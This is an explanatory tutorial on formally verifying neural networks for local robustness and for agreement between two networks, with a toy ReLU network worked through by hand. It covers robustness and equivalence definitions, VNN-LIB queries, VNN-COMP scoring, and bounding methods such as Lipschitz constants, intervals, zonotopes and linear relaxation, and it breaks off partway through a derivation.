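# Formal verification of agreement between neural networks and of their local robustness

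## Networks, properties and verdicts

Neural network verification applies mathematical proof to trained neural networks. Testing checks a network's outputs on a collection of inputs, while verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. Much of the research concerns whether a network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly, and whether two networks give the same output on the same inputs. Differential testing is a related method that requires less computation. It runs several models on the same inputs and treats disagreements as signs of error, but it doesn't prove anything.

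*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces attempts to prove programs correct back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program computes the factorial of its input. Turing could check the program against the definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for "this picture shows a cat", which is why people train networks for tasks like this. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties of networks that they can state exactly.

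### What a network computes

A feed-forward network takes in a list of numbers, passes it through a sequence of layers without loops, and puts out another list of numbers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the work of layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i · z_(i−1) + b_i)

Here z_(i−1) is the list of numbers from the previous layer (for the first layer, the input itself). The matrix W_i holds the weights, b_i holds constants called biases, and σ is the activation function, a simple non-linear function that the layer applies to its weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights and biases to fit data. A neuron is a unit that computes one weighted sum and applies the activation function to it, and neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

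Most verification methods assume that the activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It turns a negative number into zero and leaves a positive number unchanged, so a ReLU neuron is either off or on. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network computes a single weighted sum, which is easy to analyse, but the pattern changes from input to input.

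Take a network f with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.75

If the value is positive, the network's answer is class A; otherwise it is class B. At the input (1, 1) the first hidden neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0, so f(1, 1) = 2 − 0 − 0.75 = 1.25, and the answer is A. Now let g be a copy of f in which one weight has changed from 1 to 0.9:

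g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2) − 0.75

At (1, 1) the second neuron of g receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so g(1, 1) is also 1.25. The altered weight has no effect there because the second neuron outputs 0 in both networks. Engineers make similar changes when they round a network's weights to save memory (quantisation) or train the network a little further, although they usually alter many weights at once.

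Most classifiers have one output per class rather than a single number. These outputs are the class scores, and the class with the largest score is the network's answer. The small network f fits the same scheme if class A gets the score f(x) and class B always gets the score 0. Many classifiers then convert the scores into confidences with the softmax function, which for class i among n classes is

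softmax_i(s) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For f at (1, 1), the scores are 1.25 and 0, so the confidence in class A is about 0.78. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a proof about the chosen class can leave it out. Confidence matters when a property applies only to inputs that a network classifies with sufficient confidence. This confidence is the network's own estimate, and a badly calibrated network can assign high confidence to the wrong class.

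### Properties and verdicts

A property in this field has the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". Liu and colleagues write it as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where X is the region of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Albarghouthi calls the part about inputs the precondition and the part about outputs the postcondition.

Let the region be the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 2, and consider three properties of f:

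- "f never exceeds 3.25." The first ReLU is at most 4 and the second is at least 0, so f is at most 4 − 0 − 0.75 = 3.25. The verdict is *proved*, and one line of arithmetic has covered infinitely many inputs.
- "f is always positive." At (1, 0) the value is 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75. The verdict is *violated*, and the input (1, 0) is the counterexample.
- "f never falls below −1." The same style of argument says that the first ReLU is at least 0 and the second at most 2, so f is at least −2.75. That does not settle the matter, and a verifier with no better argument has to answer *unknown*.

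The third property is true, since the lowest value of f on the square is −0.75. The argument fails because it combines extremes that never occur together. The first ReLU is 0 only at (0, 0), and the second reaches 2 only at (2, 0). Much of the technical work in verification goes into excluding such impossible combinations.

A verifier may also run out of time. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every instance, and practical tools run under a time limit. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition (its seventh edition was scheduled for July 2026), a problem instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout, crash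 or "unknown" earned none, and an incorrect result carried a 150-point penalty.

The organisers often did not know the right answer in advance. When two tools contradicted each other, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample. This rule makes sense because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a "proved" verdict on its own cannot be checked that way. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

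A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated". The argument about f above is sound but incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Authors define "sound" and "complete" somewhat differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a verifier as sound only if its proofs are correct and its counterexamples are genuine. Liu and colleagues instead treat the absence of false alarms as part of completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete verifier as one that recognises every true property as true, so a program that answered "proved" to everything would be complete. The first two conventions are nearly equivalent for a tool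 that checks each counterexample on the network before reporting it.

### What testing leaves open

Suppose someone tests whether f and g choose the same class throughout the square by checking the nine points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. The networks agree at all nine but disagree elsewhere in the square, as the last row of this table shows.

| Input (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2), in both | Second ReLU in f | f | Second ReLU in g | g |
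|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1.25 (A) | 0 | 1.25 (A) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1.25 (A) | 0.8 | 1.45 (A) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.75 (B) | 0.9 | −0.65 (B) |
| (1, 0.35) | 1.35 | 0.65 | −0.05 (B) | 0.55 | 0.05 (A) |

With two inputs, a finer grid would soon have found the disagreement, but such a grid is not feasible with many inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Even if each pixel can only stay the same, darken by one step or brighten by one step, there are 3^784 variants, roughly 10^374, and no test suite covers a noticeable fraction of them. A single failing input refutes a property, but passing tests do not prove that the property holds for the inputs between those tested.

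The disagreement at (1, 0.35) is also narrow. Each network's softmax confidence in its own answer is about 0.51, so a rule that required agreement only where f is clearly confident would allow this disagreement.

### Three tasks, each a comparison

Three practical questions are whether a network f is stable near a given input, whether f and a second network g agree on a region, and where several models disagree. Each involves comparing two computations. In Albarghouthi's notation, stability requires that r1 = f(x) and r2 = f(c) give the same class, where c is the chosen input and x is any input close to it. Replacing f(c) with g(x) gives the requirement for agreement between two networks. Differential testing makes the same comparison on one concrete input at a time, often with more than two models.

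Comparing two networks is harder than checking stability. In the stability task, c is fixed, so the verifier computes f(c) once and then analyses only one network. With two networks, both outputs vary with x, so the verifier has to track them together.

Standard tools long had no direct way to express this. VNN-LIB is the common language for writing verification queries. A query lists conditions, and the solver either finds an input that meets all of them or shows that none exists. To prove a property, one therefore describes its counterexamples and uses the solver to show that there are none. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so comparing two networks meant first merging them into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lays the foundations of a version in which one query can contain several networks. A user can declare the same network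 twice to ask about pairs of nearby inputs that can both vary, or declare two networks with the same structure and different weights to compare a network before and after retraining or quantisation. A solver given this relationship can reuse results about one network when analysing the other.

Comparing outputs also avoids the need to define a cat. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that it is hard to specify what a network should do, but comparatively easy to specify that a new network should behave like an old one. However, the standard of comparison may itself be wrong. A network that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly stable, and a faithful copy of a poor network agrees with it everywhere.

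The demand for stability proofs comes mainly from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Albarghouthi cites research showing that light vandalism of a stop sign can make a vehicle's camera system miss it, and the worry that a small edit to malware might get it past a detector. Training a network against known attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand new ones. A stability proof rules out every attack that stays within a stated distance of the input, but it does not cover larger changes or changes of a different kind.

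Agreement proofs matter when engineers alter a network that has already passed its checks. A common alteration is pruning, which removes weights or neurons to make the network smaller and faster and is often followed by some retraining. A proof that the pruned network behaves like the validated one lets engineers rely at least partly on the earlier validation instead of starting again. Teuber and colleagues, for example, study networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, in the context of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

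Differential testing is useful when a test set has no labels. For example, a company might have a million unlabeled photographs from car cameras. It cannot measure accuracy without the correct answers, but it can run three independently trained models on every photograph and send the ones on which they disagree to a human reviewer. If each photograph has one right answer, at least one model is wrong on every photograph the reviewer receives. The reviewer never sees the photographs on which all three models make the same mistake. Tools such as DeepXplore also generate new inputs on which the models disagree.

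### The recurring test problems

Researchers try out their methods on a small stock of shared problems, and three names come up constantly.

**ACAS Xu** is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one per advisory. The advisory issued is the one with the smallest output, rather than the largest as is usual. Of the ten standard properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, giving 186 problem instances. One property requires the score for taking no action to stay below a set threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

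**MNIST** is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network takes each image as 784 inputs, one per pixel, and has to sort it into one of ten classes.

**CIFAR-10** consists of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies it has 3,072 inputs, about six hundred times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

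## Writing down stability and agreement as properties

According to Albarghouthi, researchers study robustness more than any other property of neural networks. On image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, they usually examine local robustness, which concerns one chosen image and the images close to it. Agreement between two networks has several competing definitions, and the same pair of networks can satisfy one and fail another. A proof of either property covers only the formula as written, so the details of the formula matter.

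### Local robustness

Let c be the chosen input and r the radius, the largest change allowed. A network f is *locally robust* at c with radius r if

class(f(x)) = class(f(c)) for every x with ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ r

Here "class" means the class with the largest score, and ‖x − c‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. With two inputs, the region is a square centred on c with sides of length 2r. In Albarghouthi's example, c is a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and r is 0.1, so each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others.

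For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.75, the largest safe radius around (1, 1) can be found by hand. When x1 + x2 ≥ 0, f(x) = min(x1 + x2, 2·x2) − 0.75. In the square of radius r around (1, 1), for r up to 1, both coordinates are at least 1 − r, so the lowest value of f is 2(1 − r) − 0.75. This is positive when r is below 0.625, so f is locally robust at (1, 1) with radius 0.6 but not with radius 0.65.

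The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Albarghouthi shows two altered versions of a handwritten 7, one brighter and one with a dot in the corner. Suppose that the first alteration raises all 784 pixels by 0.1 and the second changes a single pixel from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 includes the brighter image and excludes the dot. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It puts the dot at distance 1 and the brighter image at distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 includes the dot and excludes the brighter image. A digit shifted sideways by one pixel is far from the original in both norms because many pixels change by a large amount, although nobody would read the digit differently.

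Some properties use regions other than a ball around an image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a second network generates sheared versions of a digit, and the region limits the numbers that control the shear rather than limiting the pixels directly. In another benchmark, for networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent.

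The meaning of a radius depends on the scale of the inputs. Colour images commonly store each value in steps from 0 to 255, and researchers often write the radius in these steps, such as 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If a preprocessing step divides every pixel by 0.25, a radius of 0.1 in the original image becomes 0.4 at the network's input. A radius can also be too small to be of practical interest, as in one benchmark that covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. If the radius is too large, the region may contain inputs whose right answer differs from the answer at c, and a network that is stable throughout the region is then wrong on some of them.

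The definition above compares f(x) with f(c), the label the network assigns at the centre. A property can instead compare f(x) with the true label of c. Suppose c = (1, 0.2) and its true label is A. There f gives 2 × 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.35, so the network assigns B. Within radius 0.1 the second coordinate is at most 0.3, so f is at most −0.15 and the label is still B. A verifier would correctly report f as locally robust at c, but f would be wrong on every input the proof covers if the true label of nearby inputs is also A. If the property uses the true label, it is violated, and c itself is a counterexample.

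The true-label version is local robustness plus a correct answer at c. Researchers use it to compute *certified accuracy*, the share of test images on which a network is correct and a verifier proves it robust. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network, trained for radius 2/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 reached 57.19% and 35.49%. The verifier ran out of time on some of the images that were classified correctly but not certified, so the network may be stable on those.

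The definition also needs a rule for ties. Two classes share the largest score on a *decision boundary*, where a network's answer switches from one class to another, although Albarghouthi assumes that this never happens. At r = 0.625 the square around (1, 1) contains the point (1, 0.375), where f is exactly 0. Only positive values count as A, so the answer there is B and f is not locally robust with that radius, though it would be if 0 counted as A.

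On paper the rule affects a single radius, but tools compute with rounded numbers, and rounding can put a score very close to the boundary on either side of it. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. This effectively changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the loosened one. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its conditions exactly. If the network's output missed its condition by no more than 10^-4, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample no longer counted against another tool's proof.

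### Definitions of agreement

For agreement the comparison runs between two networks on the same input, and the region X can be any set of inputs. Networks f and g are *ε-equivalent* on X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X

The norm now measures outputs, so with the ℓ∞ norm, no output of g differs from the corresponding output of f by more than ε. This suits regression, where the output is a quantity such as a component's remaining life and ε is an error in the same unit. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) recommend it for regression in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*.

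For classification they recommend *top-1 equivalence*, which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at the winner:

class(f(x)) = class(g(x)) for every x in X

The later paper by Teuber and colleagues, *Revisiting Differential Verification*, specifies how to treat ties. Every class that has the largest score in f must also have the largest score in g. Classes that tie for the largest score in f must therefore also tie in g, but a tie in g alone is allowed. This means the result can depend on which network is the reference.

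For a network that ranks items, such as a search engine that shows five results, the relevant property is *top-k equivalence*, which means that the k highest-scoring classes are the same in both networks on every input in X. A stricter version also requires the same order. If f gives three classes the scores 5, 4 and 1, and g gives them 4, 5 and 1, both networks have the same top two classes, so the looser version of top-2 equivalence holds on this input even though their highest-scoring classes differ. The stricter version always implies top-1 equivalence.

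These definitions come apart on the small pair of networks. Recall that g differs from f in one weight:

g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2) − 0.75

The first ReLU is the same in both, so it cancels when one subtracts f from g:

g(x) − f(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2)

For positive x1, the arguments of the two remaining ReLUs differ by 0.1·x1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1·x1. Within radius 0.65 of (1, 1), x1 is at most 1.65, so f and g are ε-equivalent there with ε = 0.165.

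They are not top-1 equivalent on the same square. At (1.5, 0.37) the networks give

f = 1.87 − 1.13 − 0.75 = −0.01 and g = 1.87 − 0.98 − 0.75 = 0.14

so f answers B and g answers A. The outputs are only 0.15 apart, but they lie on opposite sides of zero. Such inputs make up about 2% of the square's area, in a thin strip near its lower edge.

The failure in the other direction is more extreme, since two networks can agree on the class of every input and still have very different outputs. Let h be the network 10·f. It has the same sign as f on every input, so f and h are top-1 equivalent everywhere. But at (1, 1), f gives 1.25 and h gives 12.5, and elsewhere in the square the outputs are up to 22.95 apart. The softmax confidence in class A at (1, 1) rises from 0.78 to more than 0.9999. Anyone whose software reads the confidence as well as the class would notice if h replaced f.

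The two kinds of equivalence are equally hard to verify in the worst case. The 2021 paper proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the later one proves the same for top-1 equivalence. The choice between them should therefore depend on how people use the output.

### When close scores guarantee the same class

A bound on the difference between two networks does guarantee the same class on inputs where the first network's answer is clear enough. Suppose that f and g differ by at most ε at x, and that f(x) is greater than ε. Then

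g(x) ≥ f(x) − ε > 0

and both networks answer A. Similarly, if f(x) is at most −ε, then g(x) is at most 0 and both answer B. Only inputs on which f lies between −ε and ε remain open. At (1.5, 0.37), f is −0.01, well inside the range from −0.165 to 0.165 that the bound leaves open.

With several classes the margin has to be twice as large. Let f_k(x) be the score of class k, and suppose that each score differs by at most ε between the networks. If class k beats every other class j in f by more than 2ε, then

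g_k(x) − g_j(x) ≥ (f_k(x) − ε) − (f_j(x) + ε) = f_k(x) − f_j(x) − 2ε > 0

so class k also wins in g. The factor of 2 appears because the winner's score may fall by ε while a rival's rises by ε. Take ε = 0.2 and scores of 1.0 and 0.7 in f. In g they could be 0.8 and 0.9, which reverses the order, and the margin of 0.3 is indeed below 0.4. In the small example class B always has the score 0, so only one score can move and a margin of ε is enough.

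The same argument applies to rankings. If the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores in f exceeds 2ε, both networks have the same top k classes. The factor of 2 depends on the norm. If ε instead bounds the ℓ2 distance between the two networks' lists of scores, two scores cannot both differ by the full ε, so a margin of more than √2·ε is sufficient.

This result can be used to carry a stability proof over from one network to another. Within radius 0.5 of (1, 1), f is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the two networks differ by at most 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so g is at least 0.10 throughout the square. We can therefore conclude that g is locally robust at (1, 1) with radius 0.5 without analyzing g separately.

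The margin argument is conservative because it allows for g being either larger or smaller than f. Around (1, 1), it proves agreement for radii up to about 0.547, where the lowest value of f drops to the largest difference between the networks. But g is never smaller than f when x1 is positive, so g outputs A wherever f does in that region, and the networks agree for every radius below 0.625. A verifier can use this fact if it keeps separate lower and upper bounds on the difference, but not if it keeps only ε.

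### Choosing a region

The strictest version of agreement puts no condition on the input. Albarghouthi states this version but calls it highly unlikely to hold in practice. It fails for the small networks f and g because the effect of the altered weight grows with x1, so no finite ε bounds the difference between their outputs over the whole plane. At (1000, 0), for example, f gives −0.75 and g gives 99.25.

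Top-1 equivalence fails instead because f and g have different decision boundaries. If two networks choose the same class on every input in a region, their boundaries there must coincide, since any gap between them contains inputs on which the answers differ. For positive x1 and small enough x2, the boundary of f is the line x2 = 0.375, and that of g is the line x2 = 0.375 − 0.05·x1. The point (1.5, 0.37) lies between them. Retraining or rounding almost always moves a boundary slightly. Some changes don't, such as removing a neuron that outputs 0 throughout the region, but in most cases top-1 equivalence can hold only on regions that no boundary crosses. If such a region is connected, each network gives a single answer on it, so a proof of agreement there also proves stability.

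Agreement on every possible input would also be of little use for images. Most combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise, as Albarghouthi notes, and it hardly matters how a network classifies them. He suggests taking a finite set S of images and requiring agreement near them. In his formula, f and g can receive different variants of an image in S, each within 0.1 of the original, and their predicted classes must match for every such pair. This is stronger than top-1 equivalence on the same regions, because it requires both networks to give the same class to every variant of an image.

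Regions around chosen images don't cover images far from all of them. When each input has a physical meaning, people can instead choose a region based on expected operating conditions. For example, the ACAS Xu property about a distant aircraft sets a minimum distance of 55,947 feet, a minimum speed for the aircraft using the system and a maximum speed for the distant one. Choosing such limits requires knowing the application well.

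Text is harder because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. For the safeNLP benchmark, which concerns questions to chatbots, the proposers generated variants of each sentence that preserved its meaning, by changing characters and words and by rewording the whole sentence. They converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contained all of these lists. A proof for the box covers every variant they generated, along with many points that correspond to no sentence, but it may miss rewordings they did not generate.

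Two further properties apply to larger regions. δ-top-1 equivalence requires the networks to agree only where f's confidence is at least δ. Global robustness compares all pairs of nearby inputs in a region, rather than comparing one chosen input with its neighbours.

### Writing the query for a tool

Verifiers usually take two kinds of file. An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file stores a network as a graph of operations with its weights, and a VNN-LIB file contains the conditions on inputs and outputs. These conditions describe a counterexample, so the user must negate the property before writing them.

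To prove that f is locally robust at (1, 1) with radius 0.5, one asks for an input in the square on which f is not positive. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line with the version number, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.5))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.5))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

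Numbering starts at 0, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The lowest value of f in this square is 0.25, so no input meets the last condition. The query is *unsatisfiable*, which proves the property. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it must also supply an input that meets all the conditions, and this input violates the property.

A classifier with ten classes needs a longer last condition. The network's answer changes if any of the nine other classes wins, so the query lists nine comparisons joined by "or".

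Because the query negates the property, a mistake in the input limits can produce a valid but useless proof. If a user swaps the limits and requires X[0] to be at least 1.5 and at most 0.5, no input qualifies, so the query is unsatisfiable whatever the network does. The tool then correctly reports a proof, but the property covers no inputs. Users can catch this mistake by removing the output condition and checking that the query is satisfiable.

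A query about two networks declares both of them. The following one describes a violation of top-1 equivalence between f and g within radius 0.65 of (1, 1):

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.35))
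(assert (<= X[0] 1.65))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.35))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.65))
(assert (or (and (> Y[0] 0.0) (<= W[0] 0.0))
            (and (<= Y[0] 0.0) (> W[0] 0.0))))
```

This query is satisfiable, and X = V = (1.5, 0.37) is one solution. Each network has its own input variables, so the two equalities near the top are needed to make the solver give f and g the same input.

For ε-equivalence only the last condition changes:

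```
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.165)
            (> (- W[0] Y[0]) 0.165)))
```

Now the query is unsatisfiable, which proves ε-equivalence with ε = 0.165. Both papers by Teuber and colleagues define the property with "less than ε" rather than "at most ε". Under their definition, the comparisons would use ">=", and the query would be satisfiable because the outputs differ by exactly 0.165 at (1.65, 1).

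The line "isomorphic-to f" declares that g has the same structure as f, while the keyword "equal-to" marks a second use of the same model file. The networks themselves are in separate ONNX files. The user attaches a file to each declared name when starting the solver, so a query can stay the same when someone exports the model again, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their shapes and types.

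Roy and colleagues let isomorphic networks use different number types, as a network and its quantised copy often do, but the query language does not allow comparisons between values of different types. A condition such as "both networks receive the same input" is then invalid. Declaring everything as "real", as above, avoids the problem, but it also permits the solver to treat the networks as functions on exact real numbers, even though computers run them with rounded ones.

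Tool support for version 2.0 has grown quickly but is still uneven. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with queries in both version 2.0 and the older format, and tools used the older one when they couldn't read a construct in the newer one. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. One of these is named isomorphic_acasxu_2026, which suggests pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both tracks, extended their tool to handle queries with several networks. The standard lets a tool declare that it accepts only one network per query, so developers can adopt the rest of version 2.0 first.

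## Proving stability around one input with bounds

Rewriting f as min(x1 + x2, 2·x2) − 0.75 gave its largest safe radius around (1, 1), which is 0.625. No such shortcut exists for a network with thousands of neurons, because each neuron that can switch on or off may double the number of patterns to consider. The fast verification methods calculate a lower bound, a number that the output cannot fall below anywhere in the region, without listing these patterns. If the lower bound is positive, the network answers A on the whole region, which proves the property.

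Take the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), where both coordinates lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The true minimum of f there is 0.25, so a method can prove local robustness only if its lower bound is less than 0.25 too low. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the inputs of the two hidden neurons, so that

f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 0.75

In this square, z1 ranges from 1 to 3, so the first neuron is always on. The second is unstable because z2 ranges from −1 to 1.

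### Lipschitz bounds

A function f has a Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K·d. If f(c) is greater than K·r for an input c, then f stays positive within distance r of c.

The usual way to get a constant for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. When distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the constant of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. In the first layer of f, each neuron has two weights of size 1, so the constant is 2. The output also adds up two weights of size 1, which gives another 2, and a ReLU has the constant 1. The product is K = 4. Since f(1, 1) = 1.25, this gives

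f ≥ 1.25 − 4r

At r = 0.5 the bound is −0.75, which proves nothing. The method proves local robustness for radii below 0.3125, half the true value.

Multiplying the constants assumes that the change with the largest effect on the first layer also has the largest effect on the second. This never happens in f. Raising x1 and x2 by the same amount changes only z1, and moving them by the same amount in opposite directions changes only z2. Depending on which neurons are on, f equals x1 + x2 − 0.75, 2·x2 − 0.75, x2 − x1 − 0.75 or −0.75. Changing each coordinate by at most r changes any of these by at most 2r. The true constant is therefore 2, which would prove stability for every radius below 0.625, but finding it required listing all four on/off patterns.

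The method suits the ℓ2 norm better. In this norm, a layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Both layers of f have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, which is exact. This proves stability for every ℓ2 radius below 0.625. A disc of that radius contains a square of radius 0.44, so the ℓ2 constant proves stability on a larger square here than the direct calculation did. The advantage disappears with more inputs, because the largest cube inside an n-dimensional ball has a radius √n times smaller than the ball's. For a 784-pixel image, this factor is 28.

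With more than two classes, the check uses the margin, which the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* defines as the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If K only limits each score separately, the margin has to exceed 2·K·r, for the same reason that agreement between two networks required a margin of 2ε. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) avoids the factor of 2 by using a separate constant for the difference between each pair of scores.

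The constants do not depend on the input, so they need to be calculated only once. Certifying an image then requires only the network's output and a comparison, which takes milliseconds. The calculation must not underestimate the constants, because a value that is slightly too small can lead to certifying an input that is not robust. Murray points out that power iteration, a standard way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Gram iteration is safer because it approaches the norm from above.

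### Intervals

Interval propagation, often abbreviated to IBP for interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range [l, u]. It starts with the ranges of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. To get the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value it does the opposite. The ReLU rule applies the function to both ends:

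[l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

At r = 0.5, ReLU(z1) lies in [1, 3] and ReLU(z2) lies in [0, 1], so f is at least 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75. For a general radius the lower bound is again 1.25 − 4r, so intervals also prove stability only up to r = 0.3125.

Like the hand estimate of −2.75 for the larger square, this bound combines extremes that never occur together. Both neurons depend on x1 and x2, but the method keeps only the range of each neuron, so this connection is lost. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case, a network that adds x and −x. Its output is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], intervals give the range [−1, 1].

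Interval bounds and the Lipschitz constant give the same result around (1, 1), but they can differ elsewhere. Around (0.5, 1.5) with radius 0.4, z2 lies between −1.8 and −0.2, so the second neuron is off throughout. The interval method therefore sets the neuron's output to 0 and finds the exact minimum of f, 0.45. The global Lipschitz constant also has to cover points in the plane where the neuron is on, and it gives a lower bound of 1.25 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.35.

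### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It describes every quantity in the network as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. If two neurons depend on the same input, the same noise term appears in both. For the square of radius 0.5,

x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 1 + 0.5·e2

Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, so

z1 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and z2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2

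The range of a quantity is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its multiples, which gives [1, 3] for z1 and [−1, 1] for z2, as before.

A ReLU needs three rules. If l is at least 0, the expression stays the same. If u is at most 0, it becomes 0. If the neuron is unstable, no such expression matches the ReLU exactly, and the method encloses it between two parallel lines with the slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λ·z. The upper line passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and its height is

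u(z − l)/(u − l)

The output can lie anywhere between the lines, so the method adds a new noise term for this uncertainty:

ReLU(z) becomes λ·z + η + η·e_new, where η = −λ·l/2

For z2, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ is 0.5 and η is 0.25. The second neuron becomes 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3, and

f = 1 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3

The lowest value is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. This is better than the −0.75 from intervals, because part of the e1 in z1 cancels against the e1 in z2, but it is still not positive.

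Shared noise terms also help when comparing classes. In an example from Albarghouthi, two classes have the scores 2 + e1 and 4 + e1 + e2. These range over [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so the intervals alone don't show which class scores higher. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels e1 and leaves 2 + e2, which is at least 1, so the second class always has the higher score.

Each unstable neuron adds a noise term, so the expressions become long in a large network. Tools therefore merge or drop some terms, which makes the bounds less precise. PyRAT and CORA, which Kaulen and colleagues list in third and fourth place in the 2025 competition, both rely on zonotopes.

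### Linear relaxation

The two parallel lines enclose some values that a ReLU can't produce. At z = −1 they allow outputs down to −0.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU between l and u is a triangle above both 0 and z and below the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, the interval rule's box has an area of 2, the zonotope rule's parallelogram has an area of 1, and the triangle has an area of 0.5.

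To use the full triangle for every neuron, a verifier has to solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints), which takes polynomial time but is slow for large networks. DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, avoid this by bounding each ReLU with one line below and one above. The upper line is the triangle's upper edge. The lower line is α·z, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1 because it never exceeds ReLU(z). A simple rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if it is smaller, which leaves less area between the lines.

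The calculation then runs backwards from the output. Wherever a ReLU has a positive weight, the method replaces it with its lower line, and wherever it has a negative weight, with its upper line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In f the first neuron is always on, so ReLU(z1) = z1. The second has a negative weight, and its upper line is 0.5·z2 + 0.5. Therefore

f ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.25

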